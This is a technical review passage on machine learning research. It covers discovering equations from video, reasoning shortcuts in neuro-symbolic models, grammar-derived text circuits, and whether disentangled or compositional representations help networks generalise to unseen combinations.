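### Learning the variables and the equation together

A short equation is easier to read than a network, and looking for one can also help to choose the variables. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, built on an earlier method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). SINDy starts with measured variables $z$ and a library $\Theta(z)$ of candidate terms, such as $z$, $z^2$ and $\sin z$. It looks for a few terms whose weighted sum gives the variables' rates of change:

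$$\dot z = \Theta(z)\,\Xi.$$

The matrix $\Xi$ contains the weights, most of which should be zero. This works only if the measured variables obey a short equation, which pixel values usually do not. Champion and colleagues therefore added an autoencoder, with encoder $\varphi$ and decoder $\psi$, and trained everything together. With $z = \varphi(x)$, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$\lVert x - \psi(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \dot x - \nabla\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert \nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot x - \Theta(z)\Xi\rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert\Xi\rVert_1.$$

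The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how well the equation, passed through the decoder, predicts how the pixels change. The third measures how well it predicts how the variables change. The last adds up the sizes of the weights, which favours equations with few terms. During training, the method also regularly deletes terms from the equation whose weights have become very small.

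To see why this helps to choose the variables, suppose two weights hang on separate springs, at heights $p$ and $q$ relative to their resting positions, and the second bounces twice as fast:

$$\ddot p = -p, \qquad \ddot q = -4q.$$

An autoencoder could equally well use the mixtures $u = (p-q)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (p+q)/\sqrt2$. But the mixtures obey

$$\ddot u = -2.5u + 1.5v, \qquad \ddot v = 1.5u - 2.5v.$$

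This description has four terms, while the description by heights has two, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 8 rather than 5, so a preference for short equations favours the heights. This preference can separate variables only if they behave differently. If the springs were identical, the mixtures would obey $\ddot u = -u$ and $\ddot v = -v$, which is as simple as the description by heights, and the rotation would again go undetected.

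Champion and colleagues tested the method on a simulated video of a pendulum, whose angle obeys $\ddot z = -\sin z$. Five of ten training runs found this equation. Someone who did not already know it would have to choose between the runs another way, for example by how well they predict new videos. They also tested the method on 128 measurements generated from the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The method found an equation with seven terms that looked different from the original but had the same form after a change of variables.

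People still chose the library and the number of variables. The method also needed nearly noise-free data because it relies on rates of change. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates out the noise.

*Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to systems driven by an outside force, such as a building in an earthquake. Its method, FLARE, estimates the number of variables from the data. The encoder takes only the system's past response as input, and the outside force enters only through the equation, so people can ask what a different force would do.

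FLARE predicted the behavior of a simulated heated plate, robot arm and shaken building over 500 steps with errors of 3%, 2% and 14%, respectively. The inputs were of kinds absent from the training data. An autoencoder with SINDy had an error of 41% on the plate, and its predictions diverged for the other two. FLARE also works on video, with errors of 10 to 17% over whole sequences in three simulated systems.

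For three systems with known equations, Zhu and colleagues compared the learned equations with the true ones. The pendulum's equation matched directly, but the other two matched only after a transformation $s = Az + b$, where $A$ can be any invertible matrix. They rightly point out that the data do not determine the axes of a learned space. But by this standard, learning the mixtures $u$ and $v$ of the two springs would count as a full success, so the method may recover correct dynamics without separating the variables. Finding $A$ also requires the true variables, which are not available for an unfamiliar system.

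### Language models that propose equations

Choosing the tools, the library and how strongly to favour short equations takes judgement. In *Pixel2Phys*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave these decisions to GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, which plays four roles. One extracts variables from the video, one fits an equation, one tests it, and one reads the reports and decides what to change.

The system chooses among three tools to extract variables. For moving objects, it outlines them with the segmentation model SAM and records their centres. For continuous patterns, such as a chemical reaction spreading across a dish, it calculates how each pixel relates to its neighbours. For noisier recordings, it trains an autoencoder, first on reconstruction alone and then again with a penalty for deviating from the best equation so far. Champion and colleagues combine these two objectives in a single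 loss.

Li and colleagues trained each method on 200 steps of a moving object and compared its predictions with the true path over 1,000 steps. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Coord-Equ is an older method that also works from object coordinates.

| Motion | SINDy autoencoder | Coord-Equ | Pixel2Phys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.005 | 0.865 | 0.991 |
| Cubic | 0.072 | 0.263 | 0.989 |
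| Circular | 0.365 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.248 | 0.492 | 0.995 |
| Glider | 0.031 | 0.913 | 0.9995 |

The SINDy autoencoder's poor scores are weak evidence about language models, because Pixel2Phys got the positions of the objects from SAM. Coord-Equ is the fairer comparison, and Pixel2Phys beat it on every motion. Good predictions also don't prove that a rule is correct. The equation for the glider lacked some of the true terms and contained three false ones, but it predicted the path almost perfectly.

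Li and colleagues argue that their method can discover equations that are not in the language model's training data. Their tests provide little evidence for this, because the Van der Pol oscillator and most of the other test systems are standard examples that are probably in GPT-4o's training data. Testing each proposed equation on the video does protect against a memorized equation that is wrong for the system being studied. A stronger test would use a system whose law nobody has published.

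### Right answers from wrong symbols

Rules can also connect discrete symbols, such as digits. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network converts images into symbols, and a fixed logical rule, supplied in advance, determines the answer from them. The training labels give only the answers, so researchers hope the rule will force the network to learn the right symbols.

Suppose the training data contain pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. All of them show either a 0 and a 1, with the label 1, or a 0 and a 2, with the label 2. If the network reads each digit separately, and reads the images of 0, 1 and 2 as $a$, $b$ and $c$, it has to satisfy

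$$a + b = 1, \qquad a + c = 2.$$

The two solutions in digits are the correct reading, $(0, 1, 2)$, and $(1, 0, 1)$, in which the network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. With the second solution, it calculates $1 + 0 = 1$ and $1 + 1 = 2$, so it gets every sum right despite misreading every digit.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Neither more examples of the same two sums nor better training would help. One of the systems they studied, DeepProbLog, calculates the probability of a sum by adding the probabilities of all pairs of readings that produce it. A network certain of $(1, 1)$ therefore gets the same perfect score for the label 2 as one certain of $(0, 2)$.

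Extra information removes the shortcut only if the shortcut gets it wrong.

| Extra information | What the shortcut gives | Shortcut removed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | No |
| 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Yes |
| An image of 2 labelled as a 2 | A reading of 1 | Yes |
| Different digits must have different readings | 0 and 2 both read as 1 | Yes |

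Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the solutions. Let $g$ be a combination of true symbols, $\alpha$ a way of misreading them and $\beta$ the rule. The number of solutions is the number of maps $\alpha$ for which

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every combination } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

Of the maps that satisfy the sums, one is always the correct reading and the others are shortcuts. With ten possible readings for each of three digits, there are 1,000 maps, and only two satisfy both sums.

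Larger sets of sums can leave more shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) gives an example with five digits and four sums: $0+6=6$, $4+6=10$, $2+8=10$ and $4+8=12$. If the network reads 0 as $t$, it must read 6 as $6-t$, 4 as $4+t$, 8 as $8-t$ and 2 as $2+t$. These are all valid digits for any $t$ from 0 to 5, so there is one correct reading ($t=0$) and five shortcuts.

Training on every possible pair of digits is enough if the network reads each image separately. Two 3s have the label 6, so the network must read each 3 as half of 6. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) calls this task provably free of shortcuts. But if the network sees both images at once, it can read a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6, and still read the 4 correctly in other pairs. When Marconato and colleagues allowed this, 97% of the DeepProbLog models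 that had learned the task almost perfectly used shortcuts, compared with none when the network had to read the digits separately.

Reading each digit separately was not enough when pairs were missing from the training data. In one experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 85 out of 100 for the sums but only 0.1 for the digits. Requiring the model to redraw the images left the digit score at 0.1. Adding some digit labels and a penalty that encouraged the model to use all the digits raised it to 96. The same combination reached only 47 with another system, so it does not transfer reliably. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, the digit score rose from 0 when the model learned sums alone to 99.8 when it learned sums and products together.

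For some rules, even complete data leave a shortcut. A car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian will always stop correctly if it mistakes pedestrians for red lights. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, where exchanging two symbols, here "pedestrian" and "red light", leaves the rule unchanged. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency. Training with the ambulance's rule as well would break the symmetry, because that rule treats the two symbols differently.

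Marconato and colleagues also found the problem in real driving scenes. DeepProbLog scored 71 for the car's actions but only 39 for the 21 concepts behind them. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 61 but lowered the action score to 68. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that preventing shortcuts without a lot of labelling is still an open problem.

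In all these cases the rule was correct and fixed. A system that also has to learn the rule can compensate for misread symbols by changing the rule. For instance, it could swap 1 and 2 everywhere and learn an addition table with the same swap. This swap changes only the names, but the system could also merge two symbols that the training answers never distinguish. Marconato and colleagues expect shortcuts to affect systems that learn concepts and rules together.

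### Wiring from grammar

For text, people can specify which variables interact and leave the rest to training. A text circuit is a diagram of wires and boxes that software derives from the grammar of a text. Each person or thing in a story has a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the people or things it involves. In "Alice walks north. Bob follows Alice.", the box for "walks north" acts on Alice's wire, and the box for "follows" acts on both wires. A question, such as whether Alice and Bob are walking in the same direction, is another box that takes their wires as input and outputs an answer.

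Grammar determines where the boxes go, but what each box does has to be learned. For example, training has to find an operation for "follows" that gives the right answers wherever the word occurs. A longer story needs a larger diagram but can reuse the same trained boxes.

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Natural Language Processing*, tested this with a small question-answering data set that they wrote themselves. In their model, QDisCoCirc, the boxes are quantum operations. They trained the boxes on ordinary computers using small examples, then assembled the boxes into larger examples and ran those on H1-1, a trapped-ion quantum processor.

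The model could answer questions about texts larger than those it had trained on. Duneau and colleagues also tried a small transformer, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one word at a time) and GPT-4, and none of them could do this. The researchers then compared the trained boxes with perfect models they had built by hand, which showed where the model had learned to compose and why.

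The experiment shows that boxes trained in small diagrams can keep working in larger ones if the wiring is right. The comparison does not show that the circuit is better at learning structure, because grammar gave the circuit the structure that the other models had to learn. GPT-4 is also far behind the language models of late 2026.

### Learning how concepts affect one another

Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, try to learn the connections as well. They insert a small "context module" into an existing encoder and decoder. The module represents each concept $c_j$ as a weighted sum of the other concepts plus a part $\varepsilon_j$ of its own. Solving these equations for all the concepts at once gives

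$$c = A_0\,\varepsilon,$$

and training finds the matrix $A_0$.

Each entry of $A_0$ combines direct and indirect effects. If rain makes the ground wet and wet ground is slippery, the entry that links rain to slipperiness is not zero, although rain acts only through wetness. Markham and colleagues accept this and do not try to recover the causal graph. They also train one further matrix for each concept, using data from interventions on that concept. These matrices share everything that the intervention leaves unchanged, so the model can combine changes that occurred only separately in its training data. For example, it can draw an object and a background in two colours that never appeared together.

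No one has to specify which concept affects which, so this comes closer to learning the structure than text circuits do. But people still have to decide how many concepts there are and provide data sorted by which concept changed. The learned connections are also only weighted sums, which cannot express a rule such as "the nearer object hides the farther one". Such a rule has to stay inside the decoder, where nobody can read it.

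## Do compositional representations generalise better than ordinary ones?

The model of Markham and colleagues can combine colours that it has only seen apart. Many researchers expected any model with separate variables to have this ability, which was one of the main reasons for wanting such variables. If colour and shape each have their own variable, a blue cube is only a new combination of familiar values. Experiments since 2021 have shown that separate variables often do not provide this ability, and that ordinary networks can acquire it without having such variables built in.

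### The first blue cube

Suppose a network trains to identify shape on images of red cubes and blue spheres, and is then tested on a blue cube. The training images do not determine the right answer. The network can use colour alone to identify every training shape correctly, but it will then classify the blue cube as a sphere. A fair test therefore includes red spheres in the training images, so that colour alone no longer determines shape.

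The test has two versions, and a model can pass one and fail the other. In recognition, the model receives a picture of the blue cube and has to report "blue" and "cube", which tests the encoder. In generation, it receives the codes for "blue" and "cube" and has to draw the picture, which tests the decoder.

### Separate variables were not enough

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) asked whether more disentangled models generalise better to new combinations of factors. They trained VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reconstruct images, leaving some combinations out of the training data. The table lists their tests on dSprites, whose images vary in five factors.

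| Left out of training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of 243 combinations of all five factors | Small ellipses at certain angles in one corner | All models succeeded |
| Every image that combines certain values of two factors | Squares in the right half | All models failed |
| Part of one factor's range | Any shape in the right half | All models failed |

The squares are the real test of composition, because the models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never squares on the right. Models with mixed variables tended to draw a blob in the correct place. The more disentangled models drew a different shape that they had already seen there. Montero and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model rely on a new image's similarity to the training images, which is enough to generalise when only one small group of images is missing.

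Even without an encoder, a decoder given the true values of all five factors could not draw squares on the right. This fits the theorem of Brady and colleagues, which requires both separate variables and a limit on how they interact. An ordinary decoder has no such limit, so it can learn to draw every training image correctly without this determining what it draws for "square" and "right" together.

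The encoder can fail in the same way. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) trained models to copy one named property from one image to another, which led many of them to disentangle the factors almost perfectly. When such a model was first shown a square on the right, the encoder's codes overlapped with those for other shapes, and the decoder drew an ellipse in the correct place. A variable that tracks shape in all the familiar images may therefore stop tracking it in a new combination of factors, and a high disentanglement score on familiar images does not rule this out.

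Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested recognition on a larger scale. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, some using no labels and others using labels for every factor. To test composition, they left one corner of the space of factor values out of the training data. Most models did well on Shapes3D, where the floor, wall and object are always in the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. Accuracy fell only slightly on artificial faces but sharply on photographs of objects held by a robot arm.

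Models with higher disentanglement scores usually predicted the factors better (correlation 0.63), but the disentanglement methods as a group did worse than networks trained directly on labels. When Schott and colleagues replaced the learned codes with the true factors, reordered and with some signs flipped, a simple network could recover the factors almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). So perfect variables are enough for recognition, but here they were supplied, and the hard part is obtaining them from an image of a new combination.

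*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports that a classifier using the variables of a beta-VAE named the shape correctly in 82% of randomly chosen dSprites images, but in none of those with a new combination. Guessing among the three shapes would have been right about a third of the time, so the classifier must have been mistaking the new combinations for familiar ones, as the models of Montero and colleagues did.

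These failures occurred in small networks from several years ago, most of which were given one object at a time. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that some of the best-known negative results cover only VAEs that represent each variable with a single number. Other researchers have found that disentanglement helps in particular settings, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation as an open debate.

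### Languages that networks invent

Representing data in a language, rather than as a list of numbers, might also encourage composition, since people describe new things by combining old words. Some researchers therefore let networks develop their own languages. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) compared such languages with the variables of two VAE methods.

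The language develops between two networks, a speaker and a listener.

1. The speaker receives an image and sends a message of, for example, up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256. One symbol marks the end of the message.
2. The listener receives only the message and tries to redraw the image.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in the drawing.

The symbols mean nothing at first, and nobody supplies words or a grammar. If the speaker uses one symbol slightly more often for images of large objects, the listener can improve its drawings by making objects larger when that symbol appears, which rewards the speaker for using it consistently. Because the choice of symbol is discrete, training uses a smooth approximation to work out how the speaker should change.

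Xu and colleagues trained each model on 10% of the images without labels. They then froze the model and trained a linear predictor on between 100 and 1,000 labelled images. The predictor's input came from just before the bottleneck, from the bottleneck itself (the variables or the message), or from just after it. Every test image had a new combination of factors.

Layers before or after the VAEs' latent variables were usually better for reading the factors than the latent variables themselves, which were designed to be the useful representation. Increasing the penalty weight $\beta$ made generalisation worse, and most of the best results came from $\beta = 0$, which removes the pressure to disentangle. On dSprites, none of four disentanglement scores correlated positively with accuracy on new combinations.

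The invented languages did better, but the result again depended on where the representation was taken from. A linear predictor performed poorly on the raw symbols. The listener's internal representation after reading the message worked best, and its advantage was greatest with few labels or few training images. However, Xu and colleagues chose the test images at random, so their models had probably seen, for example, squares on the right, but not with the exact size, angle and height tested. This is closer to the easy test of Montero and colleagues than to their hard one.

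People could not easily learn the networks' languages. The robot-arm images have seven factors with 100 values in total, so messages of seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 would be enough to describe any image. The networks did not find such a language and nearly always used the longest messages allowed. They also generalised better when more messages were possible. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256 already allow $2^{80}$ messages for about a million images, so the networks did not succeed because a shortage of messages forced them to reuse symbols. Generalisation was also only weakly related to a common measure of compositionality, which checks whether similar images get similar messages.

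### Binding roles to fillers

Another approach fixes the rule of combination in advance. In a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced for neural networks, a scene consists of roles, such as colour and shape, and fillers, such as red and cube. Each role and each filler has a vector. Multiplying every entry of a filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector gives a table of numbers, and adding the tables represents the whole object:

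$$\psi = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

For example, let the vector for red be $(1, 2)$ and the one for cube $(3, 1)$, and let the roles be $(1, 1)$ for colour and $(1, -1)$ for shape. The red cube is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every number in the result mixes colour with shape, but both can be recovered exactly. Multiplying the table by $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives $(1, 2)$, the vector for red, and multiplying it by $(0.5, -0.5)$ gives $(3, 1)$, the vector for the cube. This "unbinding" works whenever the role vectors are known and none is a weighted sum of the others. To represent a blue cube, we replace the table for red with one for blue and keep the table for the cube.

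Exact tables of this form are hard for a network to learn from images. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) therefore requires the encoder's output only to be close to such a table. The model unbinds each role from the output, replaces each result with the nearest filler in a learned list, and rebuilds an exact table, from which the decoder draws the image. A penalty keeps the encoder's output near that table.

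This penalty makes the representation compositional in form, but it does not tie each role to a particular factor, such as the first role to colour. That requires pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, labelled with which factor differs but not with its values. Training makes the two images' fillers for that role differ more than their fillers for the other roles. It also swaps that role's fillers between the two images and checks that the decoder then draws each image with the other's value for that factor.

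The table compares the soft tensor product with the best of several older methods trained on similar pairs. All scores have a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Soft tensor product | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| DCI, cars | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| DCI, Shapes3D | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| DCI, robot arm | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| $R^2$ for the factors from 100 labels, robot arm | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on visual puzzles from 500 examples | 0.36 | 0.20 |

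The gains on the robot-arm images are large and include better learning from few examples. The 2019 study of 12,000 models had not found that disentanglement reliably brings this benefit. Rounding the codes to exact tensor products made them less useful. With 100 labels for the car images, it lowered the $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.36. But these experiments measure disentanglement, speed of learning and use of labels. They do not hold out combinations of features from training, so they do not show that the model could recognise or draw a blue cube if it had never seen one.

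Later work uses tensor products to reason about scenes. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), the model can look up the shape of a yellow object by finding the object whose colour role contains yellow and then reading its shape role. The method is meant to handle new combinations, and this paper too calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation unclear.

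### Ordinary networks and varied data

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the systematic ability to recombine what they know. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, answered this by changing the training instead of using a special representation. They trained a network on a constantly changing stream of compositional tasks, so it had to practise combining parts, and it became as systematic as the people they compared it with.

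Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the strongest case that no special structure is necessary. Their tasks each combine a few modules from a fixed set. In the main experiments a module is a matrix $\Theta_k$, and a task adds up the chosen matrices with weights $z_k$:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big).$$

There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and each choice can be weighted differently. A plain network was given the input $x$ and a description of the task, then tested on combinations absent from training. With more training tasks and a larger network, it performed almost perfectly. The number of training tasks required grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

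Larger networks helped, even though they can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially many. When there are many modules, the general solution is therefore much simpler than memorising. The proof doesn't show that training will find this solution.

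For a network to generalise reliably, every module must appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only with each other. A training set of only red cubes and blue spheres breaks the second condition, because red and cube never occur with blue or sphere. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different rules can then fit the training data equally well, so no network is guaranteed to generalise. Modules that appeared only rarely also caused failures, but a few very common ones did no harm.

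A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps can generalise to many new tasks after training on only a few. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), each task was to determine whether a string of bits had an odd or even number of ones in a secret set of positions. With seven secret positions, training on 122 tasks was enough to generalise to about 6,400 new tasks.

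In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a standard image network to name two properties, such as colour and shape. They varied the number of combinations of these properties separately from the number of images. Four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80% below that on familiar ones. This was almost inevitable, because each value of one property occurred with only one value of the other, as when all cubes are red and all spheres are blue. The more informative finding is that accuracy improved when the properties had more possible values, even with the same total number of images, and when each value appeared in more combinations.

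*COGITAO* (2025) found that increasing transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters did not noticeably improve their performance on new combinations in its visual puzzles. This is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks help only when there is enough data, because *COGITAO* kept the training set at 100,000 examples.

### The variables inside the networks that succeed

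Ordinary networks that generalise contain simple, separable variables. Redhardt and colleagues described the same tasks to their networks in several ways and tested whether a weighted sum of a hidden layer's activations could recover the parts of each task. All scores in the table are $R^2$.

| Description of the task | Parts recovered from the description | Parts recovered from the hidden layer | Answers on new combinations |
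|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of the modules | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The weights, scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A few worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The worked examples are the most striking case, because the network separated parts that could not be read from the input. Some networks, by contrast, received the separate weights as input but still failed on new combinations, and the parts were no longer readable in their deeper layers. Generalisation therefore depends as much on how a network uses separate variables as on whether it starts with them.

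The same pattern appeared in four image generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Given prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt, the models succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts a linear decoder could recover from the models' activations. Differences in recovery accounted for 49 to 76% of the variation in success. This is only a correlation, and having many unusual parts may make a prompt harder both to draw and to decode.

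In the image networks of Uselis and colleagues, the structure appeared in stages as training covered more of the possible combinations.

| Combinations in training | Inside the network | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Properties hard to read, even with labels for every combination | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | Properties readable, but not yet a simple sum | 60 to 80% |
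| Over 75% | Nearly a sum of one vector per property, at right angles | Over 90% on most data sets |

Once a representation is a sum, a new combination follows by arithmetic:

$$v_{\text{blue cube}} = v_{\text{blue sphere}} + v_{\text{red cube}} - v_{\text{red sphere}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is exactly a sum of one vector per value, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to determine the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would determine the other 80. But their networks developed such a representation only after training on most of the combinations, so the structure did little to reduce the data that ordinary training needed. A tensor product has this structure by design, which is a good argument for building it in when varied data are scarce.

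A sequel, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), proves that, under certain conditions on how classifiers should carry over to new combinations, a network must represent concepts as sums of vectors at right angles. The pretrained vision models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO partly do this, and those that do it more tend to generalise better. In the 2025 tests, CLIP and DINOv2 scored above 90% accuracy on some properties and much lower on others. Both models are several years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

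*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) shows that a model whose output only adds up a value for each part cannot judge whether two things are the same. Suppose its score should be 1 when two objects have the same colour and 0 otherwise. The scores for red–red and blue–blue must then add up to 2, and those for red–blue and blue–red to 0. But both totals add the same four values, one for each colour in each position, so they must be equal. Such judgements need a further, nonlinear step, and a compositional representation does not by itself guarantee that this step will work for new combinations.

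### Reasons to build the structure in anyway

If varied data can teach an ordinary network to compose, better performance is no longer enough reason to prefer explicit structure. Explicit structure still reduces the data needed when varied examples are hard to obtain. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), networks made of separate modules can learn from a constant number of examples on controlled tests, even when the inputs have many dimensions, but only if the modules match the real structure of the task. Grammar supplied such a match for the text circuits, which helped them handle longer stories than those they had trained on.

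Explicit structure also makes a model easier to inspect. To find the parts of a task inside ordinary networks, researchers had to train linear decoders on examples whose parts they already knew. A decoder can find colour only if someone thinks to look for it and has labels. A soft tensor product has a built-in vector that extracts the colour role, so researchers know where to look. They still have to supply the pairs that tie this role to colour and find out which learned filler is red.

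If a model with compositional representations mistakes a blue cube for a red one, someone can therefore correct the error by replacing the filler for colour, without changing the shape. In an ordinary network, changing the representation along the direction for colour also alters the reading for shape unless the two directions are at right angles, which is only approximately true of the networks researchers have examined.

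It is hard to guarantee from test performance alone that a network will generalise to every combination of properties. Ten properties with ten values each have ten billion combinations, so even a very large test covers a tiny share of them, and a network that passes may still fail on the rest. A proof can cover every combination if its assumptions hold. One such assumption is that the training data connect every value with the others. Checking this requires a list of the values, but Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process underlying real data is mostly unknown. The existing proofs also assume limits on how variables interact, and ordinary scenes often violate those limits.
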